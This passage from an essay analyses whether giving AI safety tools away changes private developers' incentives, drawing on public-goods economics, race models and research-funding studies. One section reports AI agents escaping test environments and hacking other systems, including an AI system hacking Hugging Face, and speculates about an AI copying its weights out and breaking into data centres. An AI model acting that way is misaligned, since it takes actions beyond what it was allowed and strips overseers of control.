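# Open release of safety tools and its effect on private AI developers

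## What does it mean to change a company's incentives by giving safety tools away?

In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released Inspect for any AI developer to use for free. Inspect is the software behind many of the institute's own tests. The UK government's announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), listed developers among the expected users, along with start-ups, academics and other governments. In June 2026 the institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), added a guide to the surrounding infrastructure.

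Governments, charities and some companies fund safety tools and give them away, partly in the hope that private developers, the companies that train advanced AI models (also known as labs), will behave more safely as a result. The usual objection is that developers would have paid for the tools themselves, so the gift only saves them money. Both can be true of the same tool, and distinguishing them requires some terms, most of which come from the economics of public research.

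### Tools, licences and public goods

A safety tool is software, a test, a dataset or a method meant to find or reduce dangerous behaviour in AI models. Many are evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, RealityTest, which AISI presented in June 2026, checks whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks. An interpretability tool examines the inside of a model instead of its answers. It might record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, so that a researcher can look for patterns that appear when the answer is false. A safety dataset might be a list of requests for help with a crime, each paired with the refusal the model should give. The test datasets in Inspect also pair prompts with target outputs, according to Interoperable Europe's *Inspect UK government backed open source AI testing platform*.

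Open release means publishing work under terms that let anyone, including competitors, use and change it without paying. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) sets a formal standard for software. To meet it, a licence must let anyone sell or give away the program as part of a larger package without paying a royalty, and must allow distribution of the source code. Inspect uses the short, permissive MIT licence, which does not require a company to run the tests, publish the scores or fix any problems the tests reveal.

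Economists would class a tool released on these terms as a public good. In *The Green Book (2026)*, its manual for appraising public spending, the UK government gives two conditions for a public good: nobody can restrict its use, and one person's use does not affect another's. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, also describes the "club good", which use does not deplete but which an owner can stop others from using. A test that a developer keeps in-house is a club good that only the developer can use, and releasing it openly makes it a public good. The people and computers needed to run the test remain as scarce as before, though, and Blomquist and colleagues count both as resources that one user's use leaves less of for others.

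Markets tend to supply too little safety for two reasons, and free tools can address only the first. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that research has high upfront costs and that its results spill over to others. A company that pays for a safety method therefore also pays for its rivals' use of it. A public funder can solve this problem by paying once for everybody. The second reason is that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies have less reason to invest in preventing such harms when they are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

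Releasing a safety tool also differs from releasing a model's weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Both kinds of release are often called "open", and some projects do both. In its announcement, the UK government thanked GPT-NeoX, OLMo and Pythia, which publish weights alongside their training and evaluation code. Openly released models are often less safe than closed ones, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), but that concern is about distributing capability, so it isn't evidence against publishing a test. The distinction is less clear for some tools. Blomquist and colleagues observe that better interpretability could improve oversight and also enable riskier applications.

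### Cost, incentive and behaviour

The LessWrong entry *Alignment Tax* summarises two ways that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes of dealing with the extra cost of making an AI system safe. Somebody can reduce the cost, or the people in charge can be willing to pay it. A free tool plainly reduces the cost, but it is much less clear whether it makes those people more willing to pay.

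Suppose a test for dangerous behaviour costs $2 million to build in-house. A free version still costs $500,000 to adopt, because staff have to fit it to the company's systems, run it and deal with the results. Developer A expects the test to be worth $3 million in customers kept and lawsuits avoided. It would have built the test anyway, so the free version saves it $1.5 million but doesn't change its testing. Developer B puts the value at $1 million. It would never have built the test, but it will adopt the free one. Developer C puts the value at $100,000, so it won't adopt even the free version.

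The cost fell for all three, and only B changed what it does. In general, a tool that cuts the cost of a safety measure from *c* to *c′* changes the decision only of companies whose private benefit *b* lies between the two: *c′* < *b* < *c*. Meanwhile nobody's *b* moved. That benefit is the incentive in the narrow sense, what a company gains or loses by being safe. (Economists would call the lower price an incentive too, which is how the two get run together.)

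Somebody has to raise *b* to bring in Developer C. Customers can raise it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a model provider invests in safety because the firms building on its model bear safety-related costs and will pay higher access fees for a safer one. A regulator with the power to fine can also raise *b*. Publishing code raises it only indirectly, if at all.

### Four channels

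The most obvious way a free tool changes incentives is by making safety work cheaper, as in the example. AISI expects its own releases to "lower the barrier to high‑quality evaluation". Much of the saving comes from routine infrastructure. A team that wants to test a model seriously needs somewhere to run untrusted code and a way to audit its calls to model providers, and AISI reports that every such team has been building this from scratch.

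A free tool can also let outsiders compare companies. If each developer tests its own model in its own way, a customer cannot tell whether a good score reflects a safe model or a lenient test. Running the same public test in the same way on every model solves this problem, and AISI built its framework to give results comparable across providers. This can put pressure even on a developer that never uses the tool, provided outsiders have enough access to its model to run the test. But a bad score hurts a company only if buyers, investors or officials act on it.

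Releasing a safety tool can also create legal pressure to use it. A regulator can hardly require companies to pass a test that exists only on one firm's private servers, but it can name a published test in a rule. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care might also ask why the company didn't take a precaution it could have downloaded for free. The tool doesn't create a legal duty by itself, since someone still has to write the rule or bring the case.

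The last way open release changes incentives is by limiting what a company can own. A company that invents a safety method can patent it or keep it secret, so rivals have to pay or go without. Publishing the method first makes it prior art, meaning material that was already public when a patent application was filed. Examiners use prior art to judge whether an invention is new, so nobody can then validly patent the same method. This practice, called defensive publication, doesn't cover improvements a company later makes to the method, which the company may still patent or keep secret.

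For the three developers, cheapness and open ownership both lower *c*, and open ownership does so by preventing a future licence fee. Only comparison and legal requirement can raise *b*. So a funder who hopes to change a reluctant company's behaviour, and not just help a willing one, is betting that customers, regulators and courts will use the tool.

### More spending, less spending, more risk

After a safety tool is released, private spending on safety may rise or fall. Crowding in is a rise in private spending caused by public spending on the same or a related thing, and crowding out is a fall caused by public spending on the same thing. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) uses the terms this way for government-funded and company-funded research. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* frames the same question as whether public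 money is "additional" to private money or replaces it.

Inspect has produced a small example of each, though among testing organisations rather than developers. AISI reports that Apollo Research retired its own evaluation framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR, another independent evaluator, built a cloud platform on top of Inspect. The Apollo case also shows why crowding out need not reduce safety. Apollo switched because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build, so it presumably now spends less on frameworks and tests models at least as well.

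The force of the objection depends on where the freed money goes. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models AI companies as funding safety until another dollar spent there earns them as much, through reputation and avoided lawsuits, as another dollar spent on making models more capable. In this model, outside work that a company would soon have done itself adds roughly nothing to safety. It frees some of the company's capital, which probably goes into advancing capabilities, and if the work is public it does this for every company that uses it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* makes a related complaint: volunteers who contribute evaluations and datasets believe they are building shared infrastructure, while much of the value goes to the labs that train closed models.

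The model describes Developer A well but fits Developers B and C badly. The post exempts safety work with little commercial use, which no company was about to fund. The post also rates the harm from freed capital as minor, because safety budgets are small. Labs cannot hire everyone capable of useful safety research, so outside work can add to the total amount of research even on topics the labs care about.

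Crowding out could also begin before any tool exists. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest less in making safety advances if they expect to have to share them while bearing the development costs.

At worst, giving safety tools away increases risk. A developer with a better test might feel entitled to launch sooner or build something more dangerous, a response that economists call risk compensation. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* describes a slower way that risk could increase. Visible failures alarm companies and governments, which then put more effort into safety, so a tool that prevents small, visible failures may also remove the pressure to prepare for large ones. This argument is very broad, since it would count against most precautions that work. It is stronger for tools that suppress the symptoms of a problem than for tools that expose the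 problem, as published evaluations usually do.

### Compared with what?

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the intervention. The UK government uses the term alongside "deadweight", which is the part that would have happened anyway.

Suppose a company would have finished building a safety test at the end of June, but a public institute releases the same test on 1 January and the company adopts it that day. The release adds six months of testing. Testing from July onwards would have happened anyway, so it is not an effect of the release. The value of the extra six months depends on when the company launches its models. If it launches one in March, the test might catch a fault before the public uses the model. If the next launch is in September, the company gains little beyond the money it saved by not building the test. Its engineers also have half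 a year for other work, which could be a harder safety test or a faster product. The company would probably have kept its own test private, so if a competitor would never have built one, all the testing that competitor does with the released test is additional.

Public support for housing can produce similar partial deadweight. A UK government study found that where deadweight occurred, it mainly concerned the timing and type of development. Type also matters for AI safety tools. Without a free tool, a lab might have built a test for faults that embarrass it in front of customers but not for those that hurt people who aren't its customers.

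Analysts also have to decide which effects to measure. Falk, in *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D Subsidies*, separates three measures: whether a company spends more of its own money than it otherwise would have (input additionality), whether results such as turnover or productivity improve (output additionality), and whether its conduct changes permanently (behavioural additionality). For a safety tool, these would be the company's safety budget, the number of dangerous faults in its released models, and perhaps a standing rule that every model is tested before release. The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* urges evaluators to examine conduct as well as spending and output. But Cunningham, Gök and Laredo, reviewing direct support for company research in a report for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found that evaluations tend to treat input additionality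 as the core measure of success in individual firms. They also studied grants and loans, which go to chosen companies and can carry conditions, whereas a free tool is available to everyone and usually has no conditions attached.

The baseline for any of these measures is what the UK government calls business as usual, which, according to its guidance, "does not mean doing nothing". Developers already employ safety staff and have some commercial reasons to test their models. A funder will overestimate a tool's effect by assuming that developers would have done nothing without it, and a critic will underestimate the effect by assuming that they would have built all of it themselves.

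Open release makes the baseline unusually hard to observe. Researchers can study a grant programme by comparing the winners with the applicants it turned away. But when an institute posts a tool online, every developer gets access on the same day, so no untreated group remains. A convincing study needs some variation in exposure, such as free material that arrived years later on one subject than on another, or a group of firms that the release could not have affected.

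## What does economic theory predict when a safety tool becomes free?

Economists have long studied what happens when a government starts to supply something that private parties already pay for. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) gives the best-known answer, which is that the private parties may cut back by exactly as much as the government adds, leaving the total supply unchanged. Models of AI companies give more varied answers, depending on what is given away and how hard the companies are racing each other.

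### When a gift changes nothing

In the 1986 model, each player divides an income between private consumption and a voluntary contribution to a public good. Everyone benefits from the total, whoever paid for it. Suppose three AI developers each put $10 million a year into a shared library of safety tests. The government then taxes each of them $2 million and adds the $6 million to the library. If each developer cuts its contribution to $8 million, the library still receives $30 million and each developer has as much money left for everything else as before. The tax hasn't changed the combinations of private spending and library funding available to each developer, so each chooses the same one as before. Economists call this neutrality. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, count it among the surprises that most graduate courses in public economics now teach.

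The result holds only under strict conditions, which *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) reviews. The money has to come from people who already contribute, and none of them can stop contributing altogether as a result. If the government took $12 million from each developer, the library's budget would rise to $36 million, because no developer can cut a $10 million contribution by more than $10 million.

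Contributors would cut back by the full amount only if they also cared about nothing but the total. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, gives two reasons why they might care about more than that: they may enjoy giving for its own sake (a "warm glow"), or get more out of their own contribution than out of other people's. The second reason plausibly applies to AI labs. A lab that publishes safety research earns credit with recruits and customers that it wouldn't earn from a government's research, and the tests it builds fit its own models. So it would probably cut back by less than the full amount.

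With most free safety tools, taxpayers or donors pay and the companies don't. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* derives how a lone contributor responds in that case:

dg/dG = −(s·v″ + w″) / (v″ + w″)

Here *g* is the contributor's own spending on the public good, *G* is the government's, and *s* is the share of *G* that the contributor pays in tax. *v*″ measures how quickly extra private consumption loses value as the contributor gets more of it, and *w*″ measures the same for the public good. If the contributor pays the whole tax (*s* = 1), they cut their own spending by a dollar for each dollar the government spends, a full offset (−1). If somebody else pays (*s* = 0) and both goods lose value equally fast, the contributor cuts back by 50 cents per dollar.

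But if *v*″ is zero, meaning that an extra dollar is always worth the same, the offset is complete no matter who pays. Households don't fit this case, because a household that receives a gift is richer and spends some of its new wealth on more of the public good. A company that maximises profit comes much closer, since it values its millionth dollar about as much as its first. A gift gives it no reason to want more safety, so the theory is less encouraging for donors who give to companies than for donors who give to people.

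*Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?* (Andreoni and Bergstrom, 1996) analyzes a government that lowers the price of contributing by refunding part of every private contribution, and taxes people to cover the refunds. In the paper's main model, a higher refund always increases the supply of the public good, provided people want more of both public and private goods as they get richer.

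They also explain why refunds had no effect in earlier models. A subsidy works when it changes the real price of adding one more unit, and those refunds left that price unchanged. In one model, the government sets a fixed tax in advance and spends whatever is left after refunds on the public good. With a 30% refund, a contributor who gives a dollar pays only 70 cents, but the refund also cuts government spending on the good by 30 cents. The total therefore rises by only 70 cents, and a dollar's worth of public good still costs the contributor a dollar.

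### Finished safety and cheaper safety

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, from October 2026, has a formula that separates these two cases for companies that use AI. In the model, several competing firms pay a provider for access to the same language model. They might be travel agencies that run chatbots on it. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so each firm pays for some safety training of its own on top of what the provider has done. A firm's own investment is

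k = max(0, kₘ − n^ρ), where kₘ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

- *k* is the firm's own safety investment, counted in examples it collects for safety training.
- *n* is the provider's investment, counted the same way, with *n* = 1 standing for the model's safety before any extra training.
- *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general examples transfer to the firm's particular task. At *ρ* = 0.5, it takes 1,600 general examples to do the work of 40 of the firm's own.
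- *k*ₘ is the firm's target, the total it wants from all sources.
- *λ* is the cost of collecting and training on one more example.
- *b* is the size of the safety-related costs that training can remove.
- *A* measures how much the firm's profit falls when its production costs rise. It is larger in bigger markets.
- *β* measures how quickly accidents fall as the number of examples grows.

Each firm adds examples until one more would cost as much as it saves in accidents. The total at that point is *k*ₘ, regardless of who supplied the examples, so the firm subtracts those the provider has already supplied and buys the rest.

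Tsoy's model has no charity or public institute in it. This section extends the model by putting one in the provider's place, so that *n*^*ρ* becomes safety that somebody gives away. The firm's side of the formula works the same way whoever supplies *n*, so it can be used to calculate what different gifts would do. The table gives results for a firm that starts with a target of 100 and a cost of 1 per example, with *β* = 1.

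| What changes | Total safety | Supplied by the firm | Firm's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A gift of finished safety worth 40 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| A gift of finished safety worth 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| A tool that halves the unit cost *λ* | 141 | 141 | 71 |
| The gift worth 40 and the tool together | 141 | 101 | 51 |
| A doubling of the penalty *b* | 141 | 141 | 141 |

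After receiving the gift worth 40, the firm still wants 100, so it supplies 60 itself and keeps the money it would have spent on the rest. The gift is a pure subsidy and leaves total safety unchanged. This is the neutrality result again, and it holds even though the firm paid nothing towards the gift. A gift adds to safety only when it exceeds the firm's target, either because the gift is very large or because the target is very low. For example, if a careless firm has a target of 30, a gift worth 40 raises total safety by 10.

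The cheaper tool works differently. Halving *λ* multiplies the target by the square root of 2, so the firm ends up with about 41% more safety. Its safety spending falls by about 29%, because it buys 1.41 times as much at half the price. Someone who looked only at the firm's accounts would conclude that public money had crowded out private money, and someone who counted its safety training would conclude that the tool had pushed it to do more. Both would be right. (Tsoy also finds that subsidising the firms' costs raises total safety, as long as they are investing something of their own.)

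How much the target rises depends on *β*. If accidents fall slowly as examples accumulate (*β* = 0.1), halving the cost raises the target by 88% but cuts the firm's accident costs by 6%. If accidents fall quickly (*β* = 3), the target rises by 19% and accident costs fall by 41%. The amount of safety work a free tool stimulates is therefore a poor guide to how much good it does.

A real release usually provides some finished safety work and also lowers *λ*. A ready-made set of dangerous requests with model refusals is close to finished work, while testing software such as Inspect is closer to a cut in *λ*. This difference gives funders a reason to prefer tools that make further safety work cheaper over tools that complete work a company had already planned.

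Doubling the penalty for accidents produces the same 141 units of safety as halving the cost, but the company pays for all of it. A government that can fine companies can therefore get the same increase in safety without a subsidy. If the law required a total of 120 units, the firm with the gift worth 40 would supply only the other 80, so the gift would make the law cheaper to obey without adding to safety.

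Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risk. This omission matters because the penalty *b* includes only costs that reach the firm. A disaster that mostly harmed other people would barely affect the firm's target. A cheaper tool multiplies that target, so it would have very little effect if the target is near zero.

### Spending the gain on performance

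In the version of the model that Tsoy solves, a firm's safety investment doesn't depend on what its rivals invest, and extra safety training never makes the product worse. Developers of the most advanced models may have to trade some safety for performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which companies compete on performance and accept more risk to improve it.

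Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Robert Trager, uses it to explain how risk compensation could leave AI systems as dangerous as before, even after a safety breakthrough that everyone knows about. In a hypothetical example, a company's model scores 50 for performance and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a breakthrough halves the risk at that score to 5%. The company could stay at 50 and enjoy the lower risk, or raise its score to 70, where the risk is back at 10%. If its rivals are raising their scores, staying at 50 means losing to them. Seat belts and bicycle helmets also encourage some extra risk-taking, but this usually cancels only part of their benefit, whereas competition between companies can cancel all the benefit of a safety breakthrough.

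This stops when companies reach the model's "performance boundary", beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Suppose the company in the example can't get past a score of 60, where the breakthrough has brought the risk down to 7%. Any further safety improvement then lowers the risk. A small advance may therefore not reduce the risk at all, because a company still below the boundary uses all of it to raise performance. A large advance takes the company to the boundary with some of the safety improvement left over to lower the risk.

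Companies that care little about safety are likely to be at the boundary already, since nothing kept them from it. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious. But a company that doesn't care about safety also has little reason to install a free tool that costs money to run. Developer C, which wouldn't adopt even the free test, might be the company where the test would do the most good. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the breakthrough makes safety cheaper for every company.

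In the model, a breakthrough can also raise overall risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research pushes the boundary itself outwards by making AI models more capable, which would bring back some of the risk compensation.

Some kinds of safety improvement can still reduce risk. An improvement that works only at modest levels of performance gives companies no reason to push performance further, because it wouldn't protect them at higher levels. Improving only the leading company's safety can also reduce risk, but a funder can't do that by releasing a tool openly, because the leader's competitors get it at the same time.

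Risk compensation also applies better to some tools than others. A training method that improves models' behavior directly lowers the risk at a given level of performance. A test lowers that risk only if the company fixes the problems the test finds, and a bad result may persuade the company that it had been underestimating its risk.

### What happens to the money saved?

The usual complaint about free tools is that companies spend the savings on making models more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, provide a way to think about this, although they studied cheap computing power, not free safety tools. Their players buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Higher performance improves a player's chance of winning the race, and a disaster costs everyone. Performance *p* and safety *s* are

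p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α / p^θ

where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the compute spent on each. (The letters *A* and *β* have different meanings from Tsoy's.) *A* and *B* measure how productive a player is at safety and at performance, and *α* and *β* measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. The value of *s* gives the odds that the player avoids a disaster, so *s* = 3 means a 75% chance.

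When the players are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and less likely if *θ* is smaller. For example, if *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a player doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19% at *θ* = 0.5 but worsen by 16% at *θ* = 1.5. They worsen in the second case because the extra performance makes the system harder to secure, and the extra safety work doesn't fully make up for it.

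Favouring one player can give better results. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single player pushes the chance of a safe outcome towards certainty, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can stop worrying about performance and spend on safety. Smaller subsidies can make things worse. Helping the somewhat more cautious player often backfires, because its rival cuts corners to keep up. When the two hold very different views of how hard safety is to achieve, helping the more cautious one is better, at least if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. The researchers found these patterns across the parameter values they tested by computer, but haven't proved them mathematically.

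Open release treats every company alike, so it resembles the general price cut more than the targeted subsidy. A safety test is also much harder than compute to turn into performance. Money is as flexible as compute, but saving $1.5 million doesn't lower the price of experiments. A company that can already raise all the capital it can profitably use would run the same experiments anyway, and its owners would keep the money. The complaint about freed money therefore depends on companies being short of something they can't easily get more of, such as cash in a tight year or the time of their best engineers.

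*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Extra resources for every company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many companies are racing. Below a critical number, companies expect to gain from reaching AGI, and extra resources can lower the risk. Above that number, extra resources raise the risk, and companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that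 wins."

When applied to free tools, the model suggests that the same saving could help in a market with three developers but cause harm in a market with thirty.

### More companies in the race

A free tool could also change the number of developers. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each additional company makes all of them put a larger share of their resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk. They don't discuss safety tools, but a free tool that let more companies enter would have this effect in their model. Tsoy mentions work by Jagadeesan and colleagues in which a company can enter the market only if its model is sufficiently safe compared with the others. If customers do insist on that, an established developer's private tests protect it from newcomers, and publishing equivalent tests removes some of that protection. The effect is probably small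 compared with the cost of chips and researchers, which a free test doesn't reduce.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, and gives illustrative estimates of how much safety work can reduce the risk during a race. Three labs race from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure Gan borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and treats as the top of a range. Under a common limit on research, it takes 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. If the labs keep racing but each must devote 25% of its compute to safety, up from 5%, the risk falls only to 53.6%. A free tool that made safety research five times as plentiful might have a similar effect in this model. That would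 be well worth having, but most of the danger would remain because each lab would still gain as much from going faster.

In the model, openness has a much larger effect when labs publish their capability findings. If every lab did so immediately, none could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete. The result doesn't apply to safety tools, because releasing them doesn't change any lab's lead.

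*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models how the pace of safety research affects competition between two firms. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and they risk a disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, it is still an equilibrium for both to develop at full speed, meaning that neither gains by slowing down alone. But the threat of such a race can also lead each firm to pause for fear of setting it off. Faster safety research therefore doesn't determine by itself whether companies race.

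A safety test still takes time to run when it is free. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. For a developer with close competitors, the delay may cost far more than the software would have.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Online participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Winners who had played Unsafe could then suffer a setback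 that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A separate measure of each player's appetite for risk did not predict how they played either. The 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others, which looks like slight risk compensation. Multiplying each maximum by the share of Unsafe choices gives an average setback risk for a winner of roughly 51% in the most dangerous version and 6% in the mildest, so players offset very little of the extra safety. They also had no option faster than Unsafe, which limited how much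 risk they could take, much like the performance boundary.

The opponent's previous move mattered more. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just played Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the estimated effect was reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Strangers playing for £2 are also very different from a company's board. Still, if developers copy each other's risks in the same way, a tool that makes one careful developer more careful could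 have some effect on its rivals, while a tool that only makes accidents less damaging would do little to reduce risk-taking in the race.

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

The September 2026 equilibrium argument against funding work that companies would do anyway extends the neutrality result to a more pessimistic conclusion. It makes the commercial claim that outside work replaces what companies would soon do themselves, and adds that preventing visible failures also prevents the alarm that leads to more safety work. To raise the level of safety by preventing such failures, a donor would have to fund more safety work than alarmed companies and governments would otherwise have done, just as a gift in Tsoy's formula has to exceed the firm's whole target.

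The main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI system from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. It wasn't the only such incident. In December 2026, Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. On the equilibrium account, a failure was to be expected because models had become more capable and harder to control while OpenAI's safety effort had not kept up, and after it happened, companies saw much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. The warning would be stronger if the AI also copied its own weights to outside machines and broke into more data centres before people regained control, and that might be enough to bring about a treaty.

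If this is right, the incident weakens the case for some free tools in two ways. Companies that now want more security will build more of it themselves, so more of what a donor might fund would happen anyway. Further warnings have also become more valuable, because governments are now paying attention. The argument doesn't apply to work that has little effect on visible failures, such as ambitious alignment research and methods for verifying treaties. Preventing failures also becomes worthwhile again once AI systems are capable of taking over, because a serious failure may then be the takeover itself, with no chance to learn from it.

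The commercial half is correct for finished work that a company was about to do, and Tsoy's formula gives the same answer, but it is wrong about free tools in general. When a tool lowers the cost of each further piece of safety work, the company's safety target rises, and so does the equilibrium level of safety. A donor can therefore raise the level of safety without outspending the companies.

The argument about warnings depends on people seeing failures and responding usefully. Many harms are gradual and hard to trace to a particular model, so preventing them doesn't suppress a warning. Tests can even create warnings by showing the public a dangerous ability before anyone gets hurt. Safety tools also don't prevent every failure. The Hugging Face incident happened even though free testing software had been available since 2024.

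People may also see a warning and carry on. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe, and explains this as a race in which each side fears being second. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies likewise keep racing when they know that winning has a negative expected value. Such actors already know the danger, so one more frightening incident might change very little unless it led to rules that bound everyone. People who make the equilibrium argument partly accept this, which is why they recommend paying for political advocacy so that somebody is ready to turn the next warning into law.

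Safety research takes years and depends on people who already have the skills, so a visible failure may not lead to enough safety work in time. This also weakens the case for letting small failures happen in order to avoid large ones. A company that starts only after a failure will need tests, datasets and trained staff immediately, and releasing free tools early is one way to have them ready. On this view, free tools complement the warning that a failure provides, because the company becomes willing to spend more on safety and can get more for its money.

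## Does public research replace private research or draw more of it in?

In Tsoy's model, a company does less safety work of its own when it receives finished work, and more when the work gets cheaper to do. Economists have looked for both responses in research and development (R&D), which governments have funded on a large scale since the Second World War. Their best evidence comes from medicine, defence, university science and gold mining.

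In 1999, Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of statistical studies in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* They tabulated 33 results, and in 11 of them public R&D replaced private R&D overall. Those 11 included nine of the 19 results for firms or parts of firms, but only two of the 14 for whole industries or countries. They called the findings "ambivalent" and refused to average them because the studies covered such different programmes and periods.

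Most of the studies covered government payments to companies. Only two covered publicly funded research at non-profits such as universities, which is closer to a free safety tool. In one, Toole found that a 10% increase in the accumulated stock of public basic research raised drug companies' own R&D by about 5%, but only after six to eight years.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

If a discovery makes one branch of cancer research more promising, the government and the drug companies both put more money into it. Public and private spending then rise together, which looks like crowding in even if neither affects the other. David, Hall and Toole suspected that this explained part of the difference in their table, because whole industries differ a lot in how promising their research is.

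The opposite mistake is also possible. A government that props up struggling industries will spend more just as companies are spending less, which looks like crowding out.

Wages are another problem, because higher pay can increase a company's research spending even if it does no more research. Austan Goolsbee found that increases in US public R&D spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers.

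To avoid the first two problems, researchers need cases where public research increased or decreased for reasons unrelated to how promising the subject was. Four later studies used changes caused by a grant agency's rules, by wars, by congressional politics and by cloudy weather.

### Research that companies build on

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Specialist committees score the applications in their own fields. Each NIH institute then lists the applications on its disease by their rank within their committees and funds them in that order until its budget runs out. Near the cut-off, which fields get money is largely a matter of luck.

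In the paper's example, cell signalling and tumour physiology each have five cancer applications near the funding cut-off, with the same average scores. Three of the tumour physiology applications are funded, but only two of the cell signalling ones are. If each grant is worth $2 million, tumour physiology receives $1 million more than expected and cell signalling $1 million less. Azoulay and colleagues used unexpected gains and losses like these, across 14,085 combinations of disease, field and year, to estimate the effect of an extra dollar of funding.

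The researchers counted all private patents in the same area of research, including those that didn't cite any NIH work. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 more of these patents. The total wouldn't have risen if public research had only replaced company research. The researchers also found no sign that companies had cut back in other research areas to produce the extra patents.

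The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% margin of error of about zero to just over five patents. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that patenting could rise even if companies invested less, for example if public research showed them which ideas to pursue. Few of the extra patents were on drugs that had reached late-stage trials or the market. The same $10 million produced only 0.08 of these, or about one for every $130 million.

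The effects were also slow to appear. Only about 20% of the grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 1985 led within ten years to research that a patent drew on. AI developers go through many generations of models in that time, so a safety tool has to be useful much sooner.

Moretti and colleagues directly measured company spending in 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and in a separate set of French firms from 1980 to 2015. To isolate cause, they used changes in military research budgets, which mostly follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks. When the US increased military research after the attacks of 11 September 2001, far more of the money went to aerospace than to textiles, for reasons that had little to do with either industry's commercial prospects. The researchers predicted how much defence money each industry would get from the size of the national defence research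 budget and the share that such industries usually receive.

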